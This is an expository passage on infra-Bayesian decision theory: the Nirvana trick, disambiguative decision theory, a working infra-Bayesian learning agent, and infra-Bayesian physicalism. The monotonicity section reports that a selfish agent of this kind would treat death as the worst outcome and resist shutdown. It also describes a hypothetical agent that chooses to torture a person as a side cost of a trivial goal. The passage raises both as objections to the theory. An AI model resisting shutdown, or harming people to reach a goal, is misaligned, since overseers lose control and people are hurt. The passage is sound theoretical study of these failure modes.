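For the sometimes-full box, the agent has a 0.1 chance of exposing a misprediction of its one-boxing policy. D is 1, because an accurate predictor would lead to the agent taking one full box, which never happens under the misprediction. So the condition holds for x = 0.1. To use the guarantee, divide the ordinary utilities by ten and leave Nirvana at 1. The one-boxing policy is now worth 0.09 with an accurate predictor, and with a mistaken one it is worth

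0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.005 = 0.1045.

Its worst case is 0.09, exactly a tenth of the correct value. If the predictor never fills the box by mistake, the chance of exposure is zero and no positive x works.

Shrinking the utilities therefore lets the agent handle more problems, but it also gives the agent a stronger incentive to contradict forecasts of its own behaviour, which already caused trouble in the cosmic ray problem.

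### Disambiguative decision theory

Kosoy presented a simpler formulation at a 2025 conference on agent foundations at Carnegie Mellon University, and named it disambiguative decision theory. It needs a loss function L, a set of policies, and, for each policy π, the event that the agent's behaviour is consistent with π. The agent's belief is a set Θ of distributions, whose probabilities may add up to less than 1. The agent chooses the policy π that minimizes

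the highest, over all θ in Θ, of the expected value under θ of L × [behaviour is consistent with π].

The bracket is 1 if the history is consistent with the policy and 0 if it isn't. A contradiction therefore has a loss of 0, as in *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*. The name comes from how the theory evaluates a policy, which is by taking a belief that leaves the policy ambiguous and removing the ambiguity.

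Kosoy compares the disambiguative rule's recommendations with those of functional decision theory, which needs more information. For each policy π, functional decision theory requires a distribution P(π) describing what would happen if the agent's decision procedure were π. It picks the policy π with the lowest expected loss under P(π). One can get the belief Θ by putting all these distributions into one set without recording which policy each belongs to. The disambiguative agent then has to infer which policy each distribution belongs to from the behaviour that the distribution describes.

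This is possible when different predictions eventually lead to different behaviour. Formally, Kosoy calls a problem pseudocausal if, whenever P(π) makes it certain that the behaviour is consistent with another policy π′, P(π′) is the same distribution as P(π). Stability is a weaker condition. A problem is stable if it has an optimal policy π* such that whenever P(π) makes it certain that the behaviour is consistent with π*, π is also optimal.

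All pseudocausal problems are stable. The transparent problem with a prediction about an empty box is stable but not pseudocausal. Its best policy is to take only that box when it is empty, and if the predictor expects the agent to take both, the resulting behaviour contradicts this policy. The version with a prediction about a full box is neither stable nor pseudocausal, unless the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake.

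Kosoy's main theorem is that disambiguative and functional decision theory agree on every stable problem once it is repeated enough times. A single round may not be enough, even in a pseudocausal problem.

In another of Kosoy's examples, a predictor tosses a coin and shows the agent the result, and the agent then presses button A, B or C. C always pays $3. A and B pay $4 if the predictor predicts that the agent would have pressed the same button if the coin had landed the other way, and otherwise pay nothing. The agent does best by always pressing A or always pressing B.

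An agent following causal or evidential decision theory may never find this out. If it expects that it would press C after the other result, A and B look worthless, so it presses C. Its belief about itself is then correct, and the agent has no reason to change it.

To see what a disambiguative agent does, count $4 as a utility of 1 and $3 as 0.75. Suppose the agent always presses A, but the predictor expects A on heads and C on tails. On heads the agent gets nothing, and on tails it contradicts the prediction, so this policy is worth 0.5 on average. Always pressing C is worth 0.75, so in a single round the agent prefers C to A. Over n rounds, mispredictions can't push the value of always pressing A below

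1 − 1/(2n).

The two policies tie at two rounds, and always pressing A is better from three rounds on.

#### Adding a constant to the loss

Adding the same constant to every loss can change what disambiguative decision theory recommends, which isn't true of the other theories in the comparison. In the example with the buttons, the losses are 0 for $4, 0.25 for $3 and 1 for nothing. In a single round, always pressing A has a worst-case loss of 0.5 and always pressing C has one of 0.25, so the agent presses C. If every loss is increased by 1, always pressing A has a loss of 1 if the predictor is right and 0.5 × 2 = 1 if the predictor predicts C on tails. Always pressing C has a loss of 1.25, so the agent switches to A.

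The constant matters because contradictions keep a loss of 0 while every other outcome gets worse. Shrinking the ordinary utilities and leaving Nirvana at 1 has the same effect. Kosoy suggests that this dependence on the constant may be unavoidable because learning requires bounded losses, but doesn't develop the argument.

If the constant grows without limit, the result is what Kosoy calls idealized disambiguative decision theory. For problems converted from functional decision theory, it evaluates each policy using only the distributions that are certain to be consistent with that policy. It then picks an optimal policy in every stable problem without repetition. But it ignores a misprediction if the agent has even a one-in-a-billion chance of exposing it, and takes it fully into account if the chance is zero. Kosoy thinks this sudden change makes the idealized theory incompatible with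 learning, because an agent can't tell from a limited number of observations whether a very rare event is possible.

Kosoy thinks it is unclear how to define the distributions that functional decision theory requires, which makes the theory awkward to use as the standard. Kosoy therefore also proposed judging a decision theory by whether its followers would benefit from committing themselves in advance. A causal agent would benefit from committing to one-box in Newcomb's problem, and an evidential agent would benefit from committing to refuse to pay in XOR blackmail. Kosoy states a result that an agent following the idealized theory never needs to commit in advance in a pseudocausal problem.

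### Whether Nirvana is artificial

One online critic called the Nirvana trick an artificial intervention. In the critic's view, a modeller who has to assign infinite value to certain cases so that the agent will ignore them could just as well cross those cases out. The agent's apparent decision then only reflects what the modeller put in. The critic thought the failure with transparent boxes confirmed this, and said the framework would contribute more if the infinite utility arose naturally.

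Kosoy replied that Nirvana isn't necessary, because a model can let the probability of a contradictory history vanish instead. This answers the complaint about infinite utility, as does Appel's derivation of the same value from the 1-update, but not the complaint that the model already contains the solution. Someone has to supply the table for Newcomb's problem, which lists what happens under each prediction. Given that table, an evidential agent that is certain of the predictor's accuracy also one-boxes.

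Kosoy considers learning more important. Causal and evidential decision theory both assume that the agent already knows how the world works. Kosoy instead asks what an agent will do if it faces the same kind of problem repeatedly and has to learn how it works. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, can find the best policy in the original Newcomb's problem, but Kosoy says it fails in some other problems with predictors. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* cites a related result by Bell and colleagues that agents that learn a value for each action can only settle on ratifiable policies in such problems, and may not settle on the best one.

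An infra-Bayesian agent, by contrast, converges to the updateless payoff in repeated pseudocausal problems if the right hypothesis is among those it starts with. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor (Appel's pen name) and Vanessa had presented the theory as a natural way to implement updateless decision theory. Kosoy acknowledged in the exchange with the critic that convergence to the updateless payoff was a standard for algorithms to meet and not itself an algorithm. A later paper led by Appel, announced in *New Paper Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*, gives general bounds on how much such learners lose compared with the best policy. These bounds are somewhat looser than the corresponding ones for ordinary learning.

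This reply is a good explanation of how an agent could come to act well around predictors. It is less helpful in explaining what makes one-boxing rational, because the agent still learns only within the hypotheses its designers gave it.

They also disagreed about whether the failure with transparent boxes matters. For any agent, one can design a problem that punishes it, so comparing decision theories requires a rule about which problems are fair. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed a forerunner of functional decision theory, had proposed that in a fair problem, outcomes depend only on what the agent does, not on how it decides. Kosoy would also require the problem to be pseudocausal. If an agent observes something that a hypothesis says is impossible, it should abandon that hypothesis and rely on its others. An agent that kept following the policy recommended by the abandoned hypothesis would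 be "too updateless".

The critic thought learning agents should solve such problems despite the difficulty. Kosoy suspected that a theorem rules this out, but didn't offer one.

Real predictors make mistakes, but rare mistakes resolve the disagreement very slowly. If the predictor fills the box by mistake one time in a thousand, the agent needs about 8,500 rounds before it values one-boxing at the full 0.9. In a single round it would prefer almost any safe alternative worth more than 0.051.

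### A working agent

The paper on infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning, from May 2026, describes what it presents as the first implementation of such an agent. The agent stores its belief as a finite list of items, each consisting of a probability distribution μ, a scale factor λ and a constant b. An item values a plan with payoff f at

λ × (expected value of f under μ) + b.

The agent values each plan by the lowest of these numbers. An infradistribution can contain infinitely many items, but most never give the lowest value for any plan. The program keeps only the corners of the set, just as you can describe a polygon by listing its corners. Updating on an observation doesn't create new corners, so the list doesn't grow.

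The program averages hypotheses if it has probabilities for them, and puts their items into a single list if it has Knightian uncertainty about them. In each round, it compares a fixed selection of policies, including random ones, and draws an action from the best. After an observation, it adds the expected payoff of the ruled-out histories to the constant b.

In the Newcomb experiment, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expects one-boxing. The payoffs are therefore 10 for one full box, 0 for one empty box, 11 for both if the opaque box is full and 1 if it is empty. The predictor reads the probability p with which the agent one-boxes. If its accuracy is α, it predicts one-boxing with probability

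p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

If the predictor's accuracy is α, always one-boxing earns 10α dollars on average, and always two-boxing earns 11 − 10α. At α = 0.55, every policy earns the same. Above that accuracy, one-boxing is best, and at α = 0.9 it earns $9, compared with $2 for two-boxing. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the best policy at every accuracy tested. The paper also reports optimal behaviour in Death in Damascus and a coordination game.

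These results test neither Nirvana nor Kosoy's claim about learning, because the agent starts with a first-person hypothesis and only has to compare the policies' values.

Other experiments do test how the agent handles Knightian uncertainty. In one, the agent chooses between two slot machines whose chances of paying out may change every round. It knows only that the first machine's chance is between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second's is between 0.4 and 0.8. It always plays the second, even if the first keeps paying out more often. This guarantees an average of at least 0.4. The Bayesian agents in the comparison could do worse, but they started out certain of particular extreme values. According to the paper, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also play the second machine.

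A further experiment involves learning. One machine pays out 30% of the time and the other 70%, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better machine also has a small chance of costing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which machine is better, but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents in this table pick whichever machine currently looks best:

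| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, correct prior | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, correct prior | 0.4 | 1.5% |

Regret is how much less the agent earns than the best policy for the actual world. The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with a correct prior. In mostly safe worlds, it earns less because its caution leads it to avoid the better machine. Thompson sampling barely helps the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior, which then has a median regret of 595.2.

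The implementation handles only small sets of hypotheses, a finite number of outcomes and stateless problems, in which the agent's actions don't lead to new situations. It can't yet plan over several steps. The Newcomb experiment therefore uses an opaque box, and the paper has no experiment in which the agent sees the predictor's move before choosing its own.

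## Infra-Bayesian physicalism and beliefs about which programs are running

An agent that updates on "this is my policy" needs a rule for identifying its policy from a physical description of the world, and Appel's theorems don't supply one. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) propose hypotheses about the physical world and the outputs of programs, with no special place for an agent. The agent is one of the programs, and it locates itself in the world by working out which programs the world runs.

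They were partly motivated by a problem with hypotheses about an agent's own observations. In an interview with Filan (2022) for *14*, an episode of the AXRP podcast, Kosoy gave the example of a towel thrown over an AI's camera. If black pixels are among the basic terms of the description, "the laws of physics change when every pixel goes black" is only slightly more complicated than "the laws stay the same". So an agent that favours simple hypotheses would take seriously the idea that a towel can change physics. In a description of the whole world, that hypothesis would be extremely complicated, because it would have to define the camera in terms of particles.

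### How a hypothesis determines which programs run

Suppose there are two programs, P and Q, which each output 0 or 1. A computer runs P and turns on a lamp if the output is 1. Nothing in the hypothesis connects Q to the physical world. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about both outputs, so its hypothesis allows four cases:

| Output of P | Output of Q | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Off |
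| 0 | 1 | Off |
| 1 | 0 | On |
| 1 | 1 | On |

Each pair of outputs lists P first, so 10 means that P outputs 1 and Q outputs 0. The bridge transform adds to each case a set α of the pairs that the physical facts leave open. If every pair in α gives a program the same output, the world runs that program. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) illustrates this with 7 × 9. The physical facts would leave its value open only if nobody had ever entered it into a working calculator or laid out 63 items in a 7 by 9 grid.

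A set α has to pass two tests:

1. It contains the actual outputs.
2. If we replace the actual outputs with any other pair in α and leave the physical world alone, the result is still a case that the hypothesis allows.

Suppose the lamp is on and the outputs are 10. If α contained all four pairs, we could replace 10 with 00. The lamp would then be on although P outputs 0, which the hypothesis rules out, so this α fails. The set {10, 11} passes because the lamp is on in both cases. Its pairs give the same output for P but different outputs for Q, so the world runs P and not Q. The set {10} also passes because it has no other pair to substitute. In that case the world runs Q too, perhaps in some detail that the hypothesis leaves out. The bridge transform therefore implies that the world runs P and may or may not run Q.

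The full definition applies the second test to sets of probability distributions, using every function that reassigns the outputs. Kosoy and Appel justify the definition mainly by its mathematical properties, which they prove for finite sets. They prove that α can't contain outputs that the hypothesis rules out for the given physical state, and this is enough to show that the world runs P here.

Another theorem covers unreliable connections between a program's output and the world. Suppose P is the only program, and the lamp is on with probability 0.9 if P outputs 1 and 0.2 if it outputs 0. The total variation distance between these two distributions is 0.7. The highest probability that the world isn't running P is then 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, so the world runs P with probability at least 0.7.

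These calculations require Knightian uncertainty about the outputs. If the agent were certain that Q outputs 0, {10} would be the only set that passes when the lamp is on, and the world would count as running Q. Assigning a definite probability of one half to each output of Q causes the same problem, because reassigning every output of Q to 0 would raise the probability of that output from one half to 1, which contradicts the hypothesis. Kosoy explains in the discussion of the 2021 proposal that more or less every program counts as running if the agent uses ordinary probability distributions.

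### The agent as one of the programs

Now let P be the output of the agent's program after it sees a red room, and Q its output after it sees a green room. An output of 1 means that the agent turns the lamp on. The lamp depends on P but not on Q, so the world runs the agent's program with "red room" as its input. In this theory, a hypothesis that describes such a world predicts that the agent sees a red room. The agent needs to know its own source code, but it doesn't need a separate rule for translating particles into observations.

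To evaluate a policy, the agent applies the bridge transform and keeps only the cases in which its program's outputs match the policy. It then calculates the worst-case expected loss, and it chooses the policy with the lowest one. Suppose the agent cares only about its own experiences, and that being in the red room has a loss of 0.2 if it turns the lamp on and 0.6 if it doesn't. Every policy that turns the lamp on in the red room then has a worst-case loss of 0.2, and every other policy has one of 0.6, so the agent chooses to turn it on. Under this hypothesis, it doesn't matter what the policy does in a green room.

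The agent chooses its whole policy in advance, as an updateless agent does. What it should do in a green room depends on the hypotheses under which the world runs its program with "green room" as input. An observation therefore changes which hypotheses matter to the agent's next action, although the agent never formally updates on it.

Someone might run the agent's program on a history that never happened, giving it false memories. If we suppose that the program follows the policy on every input, the agent must take responsibility for what it would do there too, so it can't rely on its memory and can't learn. Kosoy and Appel therefore apply the policy to a history only if the world also runs the program on every earlier part of it, the remembered actions are the ones the program takes, and the agent's computer has given only correct results. They call this definition tentative.

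The theory can still produce diagonalization if a hypothesis predicts the agent's action too confidently. If we suppose that the agent takes an improbable action, little probability remains, so the expected loss is small. The agent therefore has the same incentive to defy forecasts that the 1-update creates. Complete uncertainty about the agent's own outputs removes this incentive in both cases.

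#### What the agent has to know

A physicalist agent needs its source code and a hypothesis about how the world depends on the code's outputs, rather than a rule for reading off its policy. In the example, we assumed that the lamp depends on P. When Filan asked how much work it takes to specify such connections, Kosoy answered that the agent should start with a prior that covers all kinds of connections and favours simple ones, then use evidence to narrow them down. But the 2021 proposal doesn't define this prior. Infra-Bayesian physicalism thus replaces the problem of finding the agent among the particles with the problem of learning what depends on its program. This is progress, because experiments can provide evidence about such dependence, but nobody has shown that an agent could learn it.

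Kosoy and Appel prove that the theory agrees with the ordinary one in simple cases. If they start with a causal first-person hypothesis, add total uncertainty about the policy and apply the bridge transform, each policy keeps its original expected loss. The result also covers agents with access to a computer, as long as the other programs on it aren't connected with the agent's choices. It fails for a selfish agent in some problems with predictors. In counterfactual mugging, for example, a predictor might run the agent's program to predict its choice, and the agent would count the simulated experience as its own.

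*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies the theory to a harder case, quantum mechanics. Its hypothesis uses the standard quantum probabilities for each measurement separately, with Knightian uncertainty about how the results are correlated. The bridge transform then allows versions of the agent with different observations to coexist, and their probabilities can differ from the standard ones. But if an observation is almost certain under the standard probabilities, the world almost certainly runs the agent with that observation. In repeated problems where the agent can always get from any state to any other, the lowest achievable average losses under infra-Bayesian physicalism and standard quantum mechanics also converge. These results are theorems about a simplified model that separates the agent from its environment and assumes that the environment depends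 on the agent's policy.

### Copies and death

The number of identical copies makes no difference to a physicalist agent. Running the program on two servers settles the same outputs as running it on one, so α is the same. Kosoy regards this as an advantage because copies are hard to count. Two servers in different rooms may seem to run two copies, but it is less clear how many copies run on one computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors.

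Copies with different observations do matter, because the world then runs the program on more inputs. Kosoy and Appel propose a loss function for selfish agents under which only the best-off copy counts. If one copy has a loss of 0.3 and another has 0.9, the agent's loss is 0.3. A copy that the world stops running early gets the loss of the worst possible continuation of its life. For example, if an agent has a pleasant first day and would end with a loss of 0.1 or 0.9 depending on its second and last day, dying after the first day counts as a loss of 0.9. Kosoy and Appel call this loss function somewhat arbitrary.

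Updating on the policy is less suited to these cases. If the agent has copies in a red room and a green room, someone has to decide which copy's observations the first-person hypothesis should describe. After the agent's death there are no further observations to describe, and Appel's theorems assume that the agent never dies. A physicalist hypothesis can describe a world with no agent. The agent can't affect its loss in such a world, so the hypothesis doesn't influence its choice.

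### The monotonicity principle

A physicalist agent can never be sure that a program isn't running. In the example with the lamp, the bridge transform always allows the world to run Q in some way that the hypothesis doesn't include. Kosoy and Appel prove this in general, and explain that a more detailed description of the world might always exist. For example, a description in terms of atoms might reveal a program that a description in terms of tennis balls leaves out.

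Since the agent plans for the worst case, it can't act on a wish that a program not run. Suppose Q simulates a person suffering, and the loss is 1 if the world runs Q and 0 if it doesn't. Whatever the agent does, the worst case is that the world runs Q, so every policy has a loss of 1 and the agent has no reason to prevent the suffering. Another theorem shows that any loss function can be replaced with one that never rises when more programs run, without changing any worst-case expected loss. The agent therefore behaves as if running more programs were never worse, which is called the monotonicity principle.

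It follows that the destruction of everything is the worst possible outcome, and that adding a separate world can never make things worse, however miserable its inhabitants. For a selfish agent, death is the worst outcome, which Kosoy and Appel note would make it harder to get the agent to shut down. These conclusions conflict with human preferences, since people can easily imagine lives and worlds that seem worse than nothing. A year after the proposal, Kosoy still considered this conflict the strongest objection to the theory.

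*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* argues that the trouble goes beyond physicalism. In its example, an agent can give a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing them for a hundred years. A worst-case agent assumes that unobserved parts of the universe, such as the insides of quarks, already contain countless copies of this torture. If further copies of the same experience add little harm, the agent has almost no reason to avoid creating one more. It doesn't assume that the quarks also contain copies of the child enjoying the ice cream, because that would be good, so it still gains from giving the child the ice cream and chooses to create and torture the person.

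Kosoy replied that this happens only if the agent's uncertainty allows anything at all to be simulated somewhere. Physicalism assumes this because doing so gives hypotheses natural mathematical properties when the agent moves to a more detailed description. Kosoy conjectures that those properties matter for learning, but doesn't know whether they are necessary. The reply limits the objection to theories that make this assumption, including the 2021 form of physicalism.

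Kosoy and Appel suggest four ways to respond to the principle:

- Perfect physicalists obey it, but humans aren't perfect physicalists. They consider this the most plausible response.
- The theory is wrong and needs a different transform.
- An agent can never be certain that death is the end. If it gives some probability to an afterlife, it won't treat death as the worst possible outcome.
- The principle is correct, and we should accept its odd consequences.

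The third response may explain why an agent would sometimes prefer death to a terrible life, but it doesn't justify preventing a simulation of suffering when the agent believes nothing would replace the simulation.

### A transform that can rule programs out

The 2025 proposal follows the second response. Its conservative bridge transform keeps the cases in which α is as large as the hypothesis allows, plus any obtained from them by reassigning outputs within α, and discards the rest. When the lamp is on, it keeps {10, 11} and discards {10} and {11}. The world then runs P and definitely doesn't run Q, so an agent that dislikes Q can prefer this world to one that runs Q. Selfish agents also no longer have to judge their situation by their best-off copy. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* proves that the new transform always produces valid hypotheses and can produce every valid hypothesis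 about which programs run.

In 2021, Kosoy and Appel had already considered keeping only the largest sets, but warned that this would interfere with refining hypotheses and expected it to make learning harder. The conservative transform does interfere with refinement. Suppose there is one program with two possible outputs, and only one possible physical state. If the agent knows nothing about the output, the transform implies that the world certainly isn't running the program. If the agent then becomes certain of the output, the transform implies that the world certainly is running the program. Narrowing the hypothesis has therefore produced a case that the transform had ruled out. The original transform avoids this because it allows from the start that the program might be running.

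The new transform also treats a hypothesis that includes no connection with Q as ruling out that the world runs Q. An agent can find evidence that a lamp depends on a program, but it is hard to see what evidence could show that nothing anywhere depends on it. The agent would need to be able to revise that conclusion if it later found a connection.

Nobody has proved for either version that a physicalist agent learns to act well. Kosoy told Filan that a first result might show that if a harmless experiment can reveal which world the agent is in, the agent does as well as if it had known from the start. The 2025 proposal identifies learning as the largest remaining gap in the theory. Kosoy, who now calls the theory Formal Computational Realism, adds that someone still needs to check the results on quantum mechanics for the non-monotonic version.
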